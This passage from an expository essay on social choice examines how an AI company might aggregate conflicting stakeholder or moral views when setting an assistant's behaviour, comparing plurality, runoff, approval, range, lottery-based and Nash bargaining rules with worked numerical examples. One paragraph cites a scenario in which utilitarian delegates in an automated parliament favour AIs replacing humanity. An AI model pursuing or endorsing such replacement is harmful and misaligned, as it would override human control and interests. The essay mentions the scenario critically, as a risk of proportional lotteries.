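| 25 | C | A | B |

C is now the Condorcet winner. It beats A by 60 to 40, because the voters who want the assistant to decline prefer C to the speech on its own. It beats B by 65 to 35, because the voters who want the speech as asked prefer C to a refusal. But plurality voting elects A with 40 first-place votes, against 35 for B and 25 for C.

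Instant-runoff voting is a common remedy for this sort of vote-splitting. It repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to each voter's next choice, until one option has a majority. Here, it eliminates C in the first round, and C's 25 ballots go to A, which beats B by 65 to 35. The other 75 voters ranked C second, but those second choices never count for C because it is eliminated first.

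| Method | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 40, B 35, C 25 | A |
| Instant runoff | C eliminated; then A 65, B 35 | A |
| One-to-one votes | C beats A 60–40 and B 65–35 | C |
| Borda count | C 125, A 105, B 70 | C |

C wins the Borda count this time because its 25 first places add to the points it gets as everyone else's second choice. In the contest with two groups, C had no first places.

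Plurality voting can even rank candidates in the exact reverse of the majority's order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 21 voters choose among three candidates. One voter ranks them A, B, C; seven rank them A, C, B; seven rank them B, C, A; and six rank them C, B, A. Counting first places puts A ahead of B and B ahead of C, by 8 to 7 to 6. In one-to-one votes, however, C beats both of the others by 13 to 8, and B beats A by the same margin. An instant runoff would avoid electing A, but it would elect B rather than C, because C has the fewest first places and is eliminated first.

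Instant-runoff voting does select a compromise if that option isn't eliminated too early. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a judge, Julia, who thinks a defendant is innocent but knows that a crowd will riot and kill people if she acquits him. She has 35% credence in a utilitarian theory that ranks conviction first, then a retrial, then acquittal. She has 34% in common-sense morality, which ranks a retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction. The other 31% is in a theory of duties that ranks acquittal first, then a retrial, then conviction. If Julia follows the most likely theory, she convicts a man she thinks is innocent, although she is certain that a retrial is at least second best. An instant runoff with these weights would eliminate acquittal, transfer its 31 points to the retrial, and select the retrial by 65 to 35. Head-to-head votes and the Borda count also select the retrial.

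One-to-one votes are good at finding such options, but MacAskill and colleagues object that every method that always elects a Condorcet winner sometimes penalises people for gaining support. Their example, recast as an election, has 16 voters and four options. No option beats all the others, so the rule in this example selects the one whose worst one-to-one defeat is smallest, which is D. Four more voters then join, all of whom prefer D to B, and the winner changes from D to B, so the new voters would have done better not to vote. MacAskill and colleagues reject these methods for that reason. They also reject instant-runoff voting, because a voter can sometimes make A win by ranking B above A.

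### When the median voter is in the middle

The Scottish economist Duncan Black identified conditions under which majority voting reliably selects a central option. His median voter theorem, published in 1948, assumes that the options can be placed along a line and that every voter's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Vlek's *Duncan Black* describes the procedure Black had in mind, in which a committee puts each motion against every other and adopts the motion, if any, that wins a majority every time. The forum post *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948* reproduces his statement of the theorem, which assumes an odd number of members so that one is exactly in the middle. If these assumptions hold and people vote according to their real preferences, the median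 voter's favourite wins.

The median voter's favourite beats any option to its left in a majority vote. The median voter prefers it, and so does everyone whose own favourite is further to the right, because the option on the left is further from their favourites. Together they make up more than half the voters. The same reasoning applies to any option on the right.

The behaviours in the running example fit on such a line, with A at one end, B at the other and C between them, and all the rankings so far are single-peaked along it. With groups of 40, 25 and 35, the median voter likes C best, and C wins the one-to-one votes. With two groups of 60 and 40, the theorem's assumptions still hold, but the median voter belongs to group 1, so A wins, as the theorem predicts. The theorem guarantees a win for the median voter's favourite, which need not be the option in the middle of the line. C wins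 only if neither opposed group has more than half the votes and the people in between can decide the result.

A few voters in the middle are enough to make a compromise win. If 49 voters like A best, 49 like B best, two like C best, and both large groups rank C second, then C beats each of the others by 51 to 49. C would still win if it were a confused mix worth only 5 points out of 100 to both large groups, even though all 98 of those voters would much rather toss a coin between A and B. The same method can therefore reject a compromise that is almost perfect for everyone or adopt one that almost everyone finds very poor, depending on the preferences of a few voters.

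Black's conclusion also depends on the options lying on a line. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, point out that it does not extend to elections in which candidates differ in more than one dimension. A hiring decision from MacAskill and colleagues shows how it fails. The manager has 30% credence in a view based on compassion, which ranks the applicants A, B, C; 30% in a view based on qualifications, which ranks them B, C, A; and 40% in a view based on the benefit to society, which ranks them C, A, B. A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30. No applicant is a Condorcet winner, and no arrangement of the applicants on a line makes all three rankings single-peaked. Rules for an assistant could easily produce a cycle like this, because they may differ in how much help the assistant gives, whether it adds objections, and which users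 can ask.

Caplin and Nalebuff describe conditions under which, even in several dimensions, no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the average voter's favourite. If replacing an option required 64% of the vote, a bloc of 60% would be too small to remove a compromise. But a supermajority rule protects whatever is already in place, so it would protect A just as firmly if the company had started with A.

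### What counts as approval

Under approval voting, each voter marks every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. This method seems better suited to choosing a compromise because voters can mark both a compromise and their favourite, but its results depend on what voters take a mark to mean.

Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in a view based on human welfare, 30% in one based on vertebrate welfare, 10% in one based on the welfare of all animals, and 20% in one that always forbids pork. Newberry and Ord specify which dishes each view permits and suggest which ones its delegates would strongly oppose.

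| Dish | Views that permit it | Weight that permits it | Weight with no strong objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | human welfare | 40 | 40 |
| Linguine with clams | vertebrate welfare, no pork | 50 | 90 |
| Lentil curry | all animals, no pork | 30 | 100 |

The linguine wins if Kira picks the dish that is most likely to be permissible, a rule philosophers call My Favourite Option. Newberry and Ord compare the rule to approval voting without deals or strategic votes. The curry does badly because the three views about welfare are forms of utilitarianism, and each permits only the best option. The human-welfare view therefore forbids the curry just because Kira would enjoy the pie more. If a mark meant "no strong objection", the curry would win with all 100 points.

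The curry also loses a one-to-one vote against the linguine, by 70 to 10, with the anti-pork view indifferent. Kira would enjoy the linguine more, and only the view about all animals gives weight to the clams. Whether this result is a mistake depends on how much each view has at stake. If the curry is worse than the linguine by the same small amount on the human-welfare and vertebrate-welfare views, averaging favours it only if it is better by more than seven times that amount on the view about all animals. A reader who thinks clams feel nothing may be content with the vote.

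The company with the assistant must also decide how to word its question. If it asks stakeholders to mark every behaviour they think is right, members of both groups may leave C blank, but if it asks which behaviours they could live with, everyone may mark C.

### Ballots that conceal the compromise

Even when the question is well worded, voters can have a reason to answer untruthfully. Suppose x = 80 and everyone marks both C and their own favourite. C wins with 100 marks, against 60 for A and 40 for B. Group 1 gets 80 points from C but would get 100 from A. If at least 41 of its 60 members leave C unmarked, C has no more than 59 marks and A wins. One member acting alone couldn't change the result, but a campaign telling people to mark only A easily could.

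Asking voters for numbers doesn't remove the temptation to vote strategically. In range voting, each voter gives every option a score, say from 0 to 100, and the highest total wins. Newberry and Ord note that this is the same as averaging if the scores are honest. At x = 80, the honest totals would be 8,000 for C, 6,000 for A and 4,000 for B. But if the members of group 1 all give C a zero, its total cannot exceed 4,000, even if every member of group 2 raises its score to 100. Heitzig and colleagues conclude that strategic voters almost never have a reason to use any score between 0 and 100. Averaging may therefore miss compromises it would find with honest scores when voters supply the scores themselves.

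Strategy is more complicated under the Borda count. In the contest between 60 and 40, group 2 can insincerely put C first and B second, so that the compromise C wins with 60 + 80 = 140 points against A's 120. Group 1 can counter this by having 30 of its members rank C second and the other 30 rank B second. A still has 120 points, and neither rival can exceed 30 + 80 = 110. With three options, any group larger than four-sevenths of the voters, about 57%, can force a win in this way. The required share rises towards two-thirds as the number of options grows, which is the threshold Heitzig and colleagues give for the method.

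MacAskill and colleagues observe that a theory cannot lie about its ranking, so none of this affects one person thinking through their own moral doubts. Among real voters, discussion before the vote may not help, because what people will agree to depends on what happens if they fail to agree. Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, imagine a committee of ten in which six members favour A, which is also the status quo, and four favour B. All ten consider C almost as good as their favourite. If the committee keeps the status quo or takes a majority vote when talks fail, the six know that they will get A, so they have good reason to block C.

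### Making the fallback a lottery

Heitzig and Simmons propose changing what happens when talks fail. Each voter submits two secret ballots, one naming a proposed consensus and the other naming a favourite. If every consensus ballot names the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, the committee draws one of the favourite ballots at random, and the option on it wins. A voter has no reason to lie on the favourite ballot, since naming anything else would only reduce their favourite's chances in the draw.

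If the six blocked C, they would now get a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B. Delegates in Newberry and Ord's parliament expect the same odds when they bargain under proportional chances voting. In the running example, both groups prefer C to that lottery for the same values of x as those for which averaging selects C, but here nobody has to report a number, and nobody would gain by exaggerating.

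The two rules can give different results when the groups value C differently. If C were worth 55 to group 1 and 90 to group 2, its weighted average would be 69, and averaging would choose it over A. But members of group 1 would block it, because the lottery is worth 60 to them. The procedure lets anyone block a compromise that is worse for them than the lottery, even when others would gain a great deal from it.

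The paper's main result is about equilibria, meaning arrangements that no group of voters would want to leave. It assumes that voters know one another's preferences, can talk before voting, and name their true favourites on the second ballot. It also assumes that there is at least one option that somebody prefers to the lottery and nobody considers worse. Heitzig and Simmons prove that under these conditions, the only equilibria are those in which everyone agrees on such an option, or on a random choice among several of them, and no other result would be better for someone and worse for nobody. A smaller group that breaks the agreement can only replace the consensus with the lottery, which none of its members prefers. If the voters were heading for the lottery, all of them together could switch to the consensus without making anyone worse off.

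However, voters may not agree on C. If two or more refuse to name it, no single voter can produce unanimity by changing their ballot, so the failure to agree can also be stable. Heitzig and Simmons exclude such cases by assuming that voters can coordinate, which is easier in a committee of ten than among an assistant's millions of users. A single person who dislikes C, or enjoys obstruction, can also force the lottery on everyone.

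Using chance may be hard to avoid. Börgers and Smith (2014), in *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules*, note that if voters may have any preferences, only random dictatorships, in which a randomly selected voter decides, give each voter a ballot that is best whatever the others do. They show that a designer can make voters better off than under random dictatorship by letting the best ballot depend on what voters believe about each other. The best ballot depends on such beliefs in the two-ballot method, since naming C makes sense only for a voter who expects the others to name it.

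Such methods can select different options from those that win one-to-one votes. Heitzig and Simmons ran simulations in which voters preferred options closer to their own position, and looked for the option that the most voters preferred to the lottery. That option was the Condorcet winner, which beats every other option in one-to-one votes, in only about 44% of cases. Beating every rival by a small majority is evidently a poor guide to how many people would accept an option instead of the lottery.

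Heitzig and colleagues later designed a method, MaxParC, that does not need unanimity. Voters rate each option from 0 to 100, and each rating is a conditional promise to approve the option. Someone who rates C at 13 approves it only if fewer than 13% of voters do not. Each voter controls an equal share of the chance of winning, which goes to the option with the most approval overall among those the voter approves. With 100 voters, everyone could rate C at 1, which means they approve it only if everybody else does. C would then be certain to win. If one member of group 1 withdrew, all the other approvals of C would lapse and the 60/40 lottery would return.

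Higher ratings make the agreement more robust. If five members of group 1 rejected C outright and everyone else rated it at 6, C would have a 95% chance and A a 5% chance. But this also means that up to five members of group 1 could reject a compromise they quite like and slightly raise A's chance at everyone else's expense.

Heitzig and colleagues compared MaxParC with other methods on almost 3 million simulated decisions. On a scale from 0% for a voter's least preferred option to 100% for their favourite, average satisfaction was about 61% with MaxParC and about 67% with plurality, approval, range and instant-runoff voting. MaxParC produced a certain winner in only about 19% of decisions. Its advantage was in how it distributed satisfaction among voters. In more than three-quarters of the decisions, the gap between average satisfaction and the worst-off voter's satisfaction under range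 voting was at least seven times as large as the difference in average satisfaction between range voting and MaxParC.

Heitzig and colleagues also let 616 people try plurality voting and MaxParC in groups of five, with real money at stake, and then choose between them. About 32% chose MaxParC, fewer than the 45% or so who would have if purely self-interested. Those whose interests more often matched the majority's were more likely to choose plurality voting. Heitzig and colleagues recommend chance-based methods only for frequent decisions that are not momentous, which might include how an assistant handles one type of request. Even then, if the company let its stakeholders choose the voting method by majority vote, group 1 could keep the method under which it always wins.

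## The argument for bargaining instead, and the objections to it

Voters using the two-ballot method name C only if they prefer it to the random draw that follows if they fail to agree. In effect they are bargaining, and the ballots record the result. Lloyd's proposal for AI makes bargaining itself the standard.

Lloyd starts with the problem of choosing an alignment target, the standard that developers try to make an AI's behaviour fit in order to avoid unintended harm. A badly chosen target could reflect the values of only part of society and ignore other views about what is desirable or safe. Moral parliaments and averaging across society are both attempts to avoid this. Lloyd argues that both have several important problems, including failing to select attractive compromise options, and that a target modelled on bargaining avoids these problems.

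The objection to averaging is only partly right, because with a 60/40 split, averaging misses C only when x is below 60. The argument for bargaining needs a specific bargaining rule, and the results depend heavily on the details chosen.

Lloyd has also helped to develop such a rule for one person's moral doubts. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) argue that averaging is designed to pick good gambles, whereas someone torn between moral theories should look for a good compromise between them. This reason seems stronger for AI than for one person, because a company that chooses between two groups isn't gambling on its own behalf, as Alice was when she bought the bed nets.

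### Multiplying the gains

A bargaining problem has four ingredients besides the parties: the options, each party's numbers for them, the parties' weights, and a disagreement point, which is what each party receives if they reach no agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the weighted version of a rule that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. If v₁ and v₂ are the two groups' numbers for an option, d₁ and d₂ are their numbers for the disagreement point, and w is group 1's weight, the rule selects the option with the highest value of

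(v₁ − d₁)^w × (v₂ − d₂)^(1 − w)

among those that leave neither group below its disagreement point. The expression is the weighted Nash product, and the option it selects is the Nash bargaining solution.

Because the rule multiplies the gains, it favours sharing them evenly. Kaczmarek and colleagues compare an option that gives each of two equal parties a gain of 4 with one that gives them 2 and 6. The sums are the same, but the products are 16 and 12.

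Nash proved that the unweighted product is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- multiplying all of one party's numbers by a positive constant does not change the result;
- no available option is better than the result for one party and at least as good for the other;
- parties in identical positions do equally well;
- removing an option that the rule would not have selected does not change the result.

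The third condition suits two negotiators but not groups of 60% and 40%, so the weighted version drops it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention an objection that Luce and Raiffa made to the fourth condition in 1957. If a party's best possible result is removed from the options, that party may lower its aspirations and settle for less, even if it was never going to get that result.

The first condition removes a problem with averaging. At x = 55, doubling group 2's scale changed the winner under averaging from A to B. Under the weighted Nash product, the same doubling multiplies every option's score by 2^0.4, or about 1.32, so the winner stays the same. Nobody has to decide how a point for group 1 compares with a point for group 2. The drawback, as with putting both groups on equal ranges, is that the result cannot reflect a real difference in how much each group has at stake.

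### The running example

The result at x = 55 and 60/40 depends on the modelling choices of where to put the disagreement point and whether to let the parties agree on a lottery.

| Disagreement point | Lotteries allowed | Result | Group 1 gets | Group 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no | C | 55 | 55 |
| (0, 0) | yes | C with chance 8/9, A with chance 1/9 | 60 | about 49 |
| (60, 40) | yes | C about 79%, A about 21% | about 64 | about 44 |

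In the first row, each group's disagreement point is its worst option. A then scores 100^0.6 × 0^0.4, which is zero, and B scores zero too. C scores 55 and wins. But C would also win at x = 1, when both groups would much rather toss a coin between A and B. Without lotteries, the rule selects even a terrible compromise when each extreme leaves one group with nothing.

Now suppose the groups can agree on a chance q of A and a chance 1 − q of C. Group 1 gets 55 + 45q and group 2 gets 55 − 55q. Raising q helps group 1 and hurts group 2, and the product is highest where the weighted proportional gain equals the weighted proportional loss:

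0.6 × 45/(55 + 45q) = 0.4 × 55/(55 − 55q)

This gives q = 1/9. The same calculation works for any x from 50 to 60, where the rule adds a small chance of A to bring group 1 to exactly 60 points. If x is 60 or more, the rule selects C outright. If x is below 50, it selects a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B.

The third row uses that lottery as the disagreement point, the outcome if talks fail, as Heitzig and Simmons do. Group 1 would now reject C on its own, because it would get 55 from C and 60 from the lottery. If A is chosen with probability q and C otherwise, group 1 gains 45q − 5 over the lottery and group 2 gains 15 − 55q. The weighted product of these gains is highest when q is about 0.21.

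Starting from (60, 40) makes it harder for C to win outright. At x = 70, both groups prefer C to the disagreement point by a wide margin, but the rule still gives A a chance of about 12% because group 1 starts from a stronger position. The rule selects C for certain only when x is at least about 77, whereas averaging does so from 60. Anyone who recommends bargaining because it favours compromise options more than averaging does should therefore say which disagreement point they mean.

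The parties may also be able to agree on something better than a lottery. The redesigned C with the objections in a short note was worth 75 to group 1 and 45 to group 2. Both groups prefer that to the lottery in the third row, and users would not get different answers by chance.

### What happens if nobody agrees

When people bargain, there is usually a fact about what will happen if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that there is no such fact for moral theories in one person's head, because their "bargaining" is only a metaphor. They consider several candidates for this disagreement point: the worst available result for each theory, a lottery in which each theory gets its favourite option with probability equal to its weight, or something fixed from outside, such as doing nothing. None is obviously correct.

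For the company with the assistant, the most natural starting point for bargaining is whatever the assistant does now. If it already writes the speeches, group 1 has 100 points without an agreement and cannot gain from one, so A stays. If it already declines, B stays for the same reason. A bargaining rule that starts from the status quo would therefore never select C in this dispute, however high x was.

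Starting from some common disaster causes a different problem because, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note, a party with little to gain from agreement has a stronger bargaining position. Suppose that A, B and lotteries between them are the only options, and that the company will withdraw the assistant if talks fail. Group 2 rates withdrawal at 0, the same as A. Group 1 depends on the assistant for its work and rates withdrawal at −100. The rule then gives A only a 20% chance and B 80%, although 60% of the stakeholders want A. This may accurately predict how a hard negotiation would end, but it gives group 1 less than it deserves.

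In extreme cases, the same mechanism lets a tiny group decide. If group 2 were 1% of the population and rated withdrawal at −1, while everyone else rated it at −20,000, the rule would select B. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the Nash solution is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than averaging but not immune. Kaczmarek and colleagues are more confident that it resists fanaticism. They imagine a donor who can save a child's life or support a charity that, on a religion the donor hardly believes in, saves souls from hell. Multiplying the religious theory's numbers by any amount doesn't change the Nash solution, so enormous stakes alone cannot determine the decision. That is correct, but it doesn't cover cases like the 1% example, where the disagreement point is extreme.

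Because bargaining measures gains from a disagreement point, adding a bad option to the list can also change which option wins. Abdullah, the grant-maker, had three serious applications and one for injecting rats with random chemicals. If each theory's disagreement point is its worst score among the three serious applications, the disease project wins, with gains of 5 for the all-species theory and 9 for the other, because each of the other two projects gives one theory no gain. If the rat experiments count, the all-species theory's disagreement point falls from 10 to −50. The gains are then 60 and 10 for the cash transfers and 65 and 9 for the disease project, so the cash transfers win by 600 to 585 when the gains are multiplied. The same reversal occurred with averaging, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose the same remedy, counting only options on the Pareto front.

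### Where bargaining and averaging part

Bargaining and averaging gave the same result in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's test with options worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). When the disagreement point is the worst available result and lotteries are allowed, both rules choose (0.7, 0.7) at weights between 0.3 and 0.7.

The two rules coincide here for a reason. Maximising the product is the same as maximising

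w × log(v₁ − d₁) + (1 − w) × log(v₂ − d₂)

which is averaging applied to the logarithms of the gains. A further point adds less to the logarithm the more a group has already gained. In the middle option both theories have gained the same amount, so a further point counts equally for each apart from the weights, just as it does under averaging.

Outside that range, averaging and bargaining give different results. At a weight of 0.8, averaging switches to the majority's favourite and leaves the minority with nothing. The bargaining solution gives the middle option a two-thirds chance and the majority's favourite a one-third chance, so the minority gets about 0.47 in expectation. In this test, bargaining adds a lottery, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that the lottery is an improvement.

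Suppose two theories have equal weight and the disagreement point is (0, 0). One policy gives the first theory 2 points and the second theory 1. Another tosses a fair coin to decide which theory gets 2 and which gets 1. Averaging scores both policies at 1.5. The Nash product is about 1.41 for the fixed policy and 1.5 for the coin toss, even though both policies always leave one theory with 2 and the other with 1. The rule protects each theory from a low expected score, but not from a terrible outcome. For example, at x = 50 and equal weights, it gives the same score to C for certain and a coin toss between A and B.

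This is the basis of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's objection about James, the donor who feels drawn to splitting his money. If value rises in proportion to spending, the bargaining rule with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 ranks a 60/40 split equal to the weighted coin toss that they think most such donors would dislike. The objection is weaker if returns diminish. If each cause's value grows with the square root of its money, the rule ranks the 60/40 split above the coin toss. It still gives the first cause 60%, while averaging gives it 69%.

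The preference for lotteries also violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which implies that a lottery between two equally good options is as good as either. With equal weights and the disagreement point at (0, 0), A and B each score zero under bargaining, but a fair toss between them scores 50. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not count this as an objection in itself, since any rule that really differs from averaging must break some axiom of this kind. Harsanyi's theorem relies on the independence axiom, but the hospital in Diamond's example breaks it by tossing a coin for the kidney. A reader who agrees with Diamond therefore has a reason to like this feature of bargaining. At x = 45, group 2 does not get the coin toss that both groups prefer to C under averaging, but it gets a 40% chance of B under bargaining.

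### One decision or several

Averaging handled Jenny's two choices well, but they are harder for bargaining. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory. The first number in each cell is for the utilitarian theory.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund work on extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support local homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

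If she treats this as one decision among four options, the Nash solution is to let two die and fund the work on extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories. If she treats it as two decisions, each has only two options, and the theories disagree about which is better. The Nash solution is then a lottery weighted by credence, so she should toss a fair coin to decide whether to kill someone and another to decide where the money goes. This makes all four combinations equally likely, and the expected score is 0 on both theories. Deciding separately prevents a trade in which each theory concedes the issue it gives little weight in return for the one it gives the most.

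Bundling also lets bargaining respond to stakes without a common scale. The rule uses only the fact that, within each theory, one issue matters far more than the other. It does not need to compare how much the killing matters under one theory with how much the money matters under the other.

Jenny could avoid the coin tosses by always considering all her choices together, but nobody can list the choices of a lifetime and bargain over them at once. Any smaller bundle seems arbitrary, and a different bundle may give a different answer. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds, and Kaczmarek and colleagues call it the main challenge for bargaining approaches. A company that settled political speeches, medical advice and violent fiction one at a time would miss trades that both groups wanted. If it settled them as a package, it would have to explain why it included those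 three issues and no others.

A single bargain over everything also has to last. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lloyd accepted the worry that the most obvious way of setting up an internal bargain or parliament would leave a person ruled by the "dead hand" of their past beliefs. A company's agreement might similarly bind newcomers who had no part in it.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to a version of averaging that sets the scales by the spread of each theory's scores, because of the small-worlds problem and the way bargaining handles lotteries. In the article published in 2024, they leave open which of the two is better. They find that both do much of what people had hoped a moral parliament would do.

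### Delegates who expect a lottery

Newberry and Ord's moral parliament combines bargaining with a vote. Before voting, delegates can trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise. The delegates expect proportional chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord distinguish this from picking a random dictator, which is mathematically similar, because the winning ballot may be for a compromise that delegates agreed on before the vote.

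Proportional chances give the groups a reason to bargain because every vote changes the odds. Group 1's 60 delegates can ignore the other 40 under plurality voting, but under proportional chances, ignoring them means a 40% chance of B, which group 1 rates at 0. At x = 55, group 1 will not agree that everyone should vote for C, but it can offer to move some of its votes to C. If 21 of its delegates vote for A and everyone else votes for C, the chances are those in the third row of the table, and both groups do better than without a deal.

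The delegates believe a lottery will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes wins. This matters at x = 55, where C gets 79 votes and wins outright. The exact terms of the deal hardly matter, because any deal that both groups prefer to the 60/40 lottery, and that could not be improved for both, gives C between about 73% and 89% of the votes. So this parliament selects the compromise that averaging rejects, and Lloyd's criticism of voting-based proposals does not apply to it in this case.

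Group 1 has some reason to complain, though. Its delegates agreed to the deal because they expected 64 points, but they get 55, which is less than the 60 they expected without a deal. In other cases, the deception hurts the minority. With a 90/10 split and the same x, the Nash bargain gives C about 19% of the votes, so A wins and group 2 gets nothing from negotiating. With a 60/40 split and x = 45, no deal involving C is worth making, and A wins by 60 votes to 40. A real lottery would avoid these surprises but would sometimes select an option that almost everyone rejects.

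That possibility matters more when a view is dangerous as well as unpopular. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* describes an automated parliament in which utilitarian delegates want AIs to replace humanity and Kantian delegates adamantly oppose this. If each faction really had a chance of winning proportional to its size, even a 1% faction with such an aim would have a 1% chance of getting its way unless the others made concessions to it. The worse its aim, the more they would have to concede.

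Newberry and Ord are more concerned about intransitivity, meaning preferences that run in a circle, as in the hiring decision. They also warn that if a parliament takes narrow decisions one at a time, a person can end up with a combination of choices that every theory considers worse than another available combination.

Putting more decisions into one session reduces the problem, and a session covering everything would eliminate it, but nobody could work out what such a parliament would decide. Newberry and Ord settle for convening the parliament when common sense suggests it, for decisions with real moral stakes and fairly clear options. They also think that avoiding fanaticism almost requires accepting intransitivity. They cite Beckstead, who showed that any approach to factual uncertainty must be reckless about tiny chances of huge gains, objectionably timid about them, or intransitive.

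### Giving each view its own share

Kaczmarek and colleagues choose a disagreement point that none of these earlier proposals uses. Their Moral Marketplace Theory treats each moral theory as an agent that owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. Each theory can spend its share as it likes or make contracts with the others. The disagreement point is the outcome if each spends its share on what it most favours.

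In their first case, Jane is giving away her fortune and can't decide between deworming pills for distant children and soup kitchens near home. Suppose she has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup, and 40% in one on which the reverse is true. Averaging sends everything to deworming. In the marketplace, no trade would improve the outcome according to both theories, so 60% of the money goes to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider this the intuitive answer and say that some philanthropists already divide very large sums in roughly this way.

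Splitting resources can also be disastrous. In one example, a flood threatens giraffes in one mineshaft and canaries in another. Two theories favour blocking different shafts with bricks, but partly blocking both would kill all the animals. Dividing the bricks in proportion to credence in each theory would therefore produce the outcome that both theories rank worst.

Contracts are meant to prevent this sort of waste. In another case, Jane is equally torn between a theory that wants more people to be born and one that wants fewer. If each spends its half of the money, one pays for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both theories see some value in bed nets against malaria, though neither ranks them first. Let f, c and m be the fractions of the money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the theories' values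 as

10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m

At the disagreement point, f = c = 0.5, so both values are 0. The product of the gains simplifies to 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is highest when all the money goes to malaria. The bed nets are a compromise option that both theories rank above the even split. But each theory acting alone would still choose its own cause, whatever the other did, so the improvement requires a binding contract.

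The marketplace makes clear what happens without agreement, but only by assuming that each theory owns its share. Someone who thinks Jane should send everything to the better charity will reject that assumption, and the bargaining that follows gives them no other reason to accept a split. The approach also fits money better than rules of conduct. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that nobody can half-push a man in front of a runaway trolley. The assistant's behaviour is similarly hard to divide, although the company could let group 1 decide 60% of the requests and group 2 the rest. That would bring back the (60, 40) disagreement point and the lottery between A and C.

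### Whether the dispute calls for a bargain

All these proposals assume that the right response to disagreement is a compromise. Robinson distinguishes three kinds of solution. A moral solution applies a moral theory or principle, largely without regard to who disagrees with whom. A compromise solution starts from the disagreement and aims at a fair result. An epistemic solution uses people's opinions as evidence of the moral truth. Robinson says that writers on AI have defended all three kinds but have rarely explained why theirs is the right one, and suggests thinking about the choice in terms of moral risk.

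For the speech on assisted dying, a company that applies its own moral theory risks imposing a mistake on everyone. If it compromises, it risks giving a seriously wrong view influence it should not have. If it treats opinions as evidence, it risks following a majority that has no special insight. The bargaining rule does not help the company choose among these approaches, because its inputs are what people want and how many people want it. Good arguments for a view affect the result only if they win it more supporters.

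Disagreement about facts makes the problem worse. Suppose that group 1 is 80% confident that AI-written speeches change few votes, and group 2 is 80% confident that they change many. The groups could agree to run a study and adopt A if the effect is small and B if it is large. Each group expects 80 points from this deal, so at x = 55 both prefer it to C. But their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one group is agreeing because its estimate is wrong. A bargaining rule that accepts each side's expectations would approve the deal. Someone looking for an epistemic solution would instead ask why the groups' estimates are so far apart.

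### Contracts for machines

Contractualism is the view that moral rules are justified because people would, or reasonably could, agree to them. Moore and colleagues treat the Nash product as a contractualist alternative to adding up utilities. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, proposes the view as a theory of how people make moral judgements. On this theory, the ideal judgement is one that rational bargainers would agree to, but people cannot negotiate every encounter, so they use rules and rough estimates of consequences, which take less time and effort. An AI built in the same way would follow a settled rule for ordinary requests and simulate a negotiation when a case was unusual or the stakes were high.

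Other proposals call for agreement on the rules themselves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that adding up human preferences does not give an adequate target. It recommends standards suited to an AI's social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, which the affected people would negotiate and agree on. *A Matter of Principle?*, which Geoffrey Keeling co-wrote, objects that existing targets give too little guidance when several parties are involved and neglect the need to justify an AI's conduct to the people it affects. It proposes aligning AI with principles that come out of fair processes. On this view, the company would have to defend its procedure to group 2 and could not just point to a high total.

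Schuster and Kilov object that the current methods of crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and training on a written constitution lack legitimacy. A contractualist can answer this objection if the agreement is real. A negotiation among actual stakeholders might supply some of the missing legitimacy. A simulated negotiation is harder to defend this way, because nobody in group 2 has consented to anything. At most, the simulation predicts what the group's members would accept, and the prediction may be wrong.

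People who want a fair agreement can also disagree about which agreement is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* describes this problem for AI systems that negotiate with one another. When several outcomes would each benefit everyone but favour different parties, systems with different principles of fairness may fail to cooperate at all. The two groups could have the same problem. Suppose the company will withdraw the assistant if they don't agree, which both groups rate at 0, and they are choosing between C at (55, 55) and the redesigned version at (75, 45). Group 1 can cite the weighted Nash product, which is about 61 for the redesigned version and 55 for C. Group 2 can reply that the worse-off side should gain as much as possible, which favours C. Both groups would be far better off with either version than without the assistant, but neither has to accept the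 other's principle.

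## What people choose in experiments

Group 1 and group 2 could each cite a different principle of fairness to support a different version of the compromise. Experiments can test whether people who have never read bargaining theory share either principle. In some experiments, participants judge how to balance other people's interests. In others, they vote or bargain for money, which shows what they will accept for themselves.

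### Judging a compromise between other people

Moore and colleagues asked participants to imagine that a local health department wanted advice on three proposals. Each proposal would help three groups of 33 people, but by different amounts. Depending on the scenario, the benefit was a shorter wait for an appointment, a shorter journey, a cheaper visit or a longer life. Participants had to pick the "best compromise".

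In one scenario, the proposals would reduce the average cost of a medical visit. The groups are the same size, so the proposals can be compared by adding or multiplying the savings without weighting them.

| Proposal | Group apple | Group bee | Group cow | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

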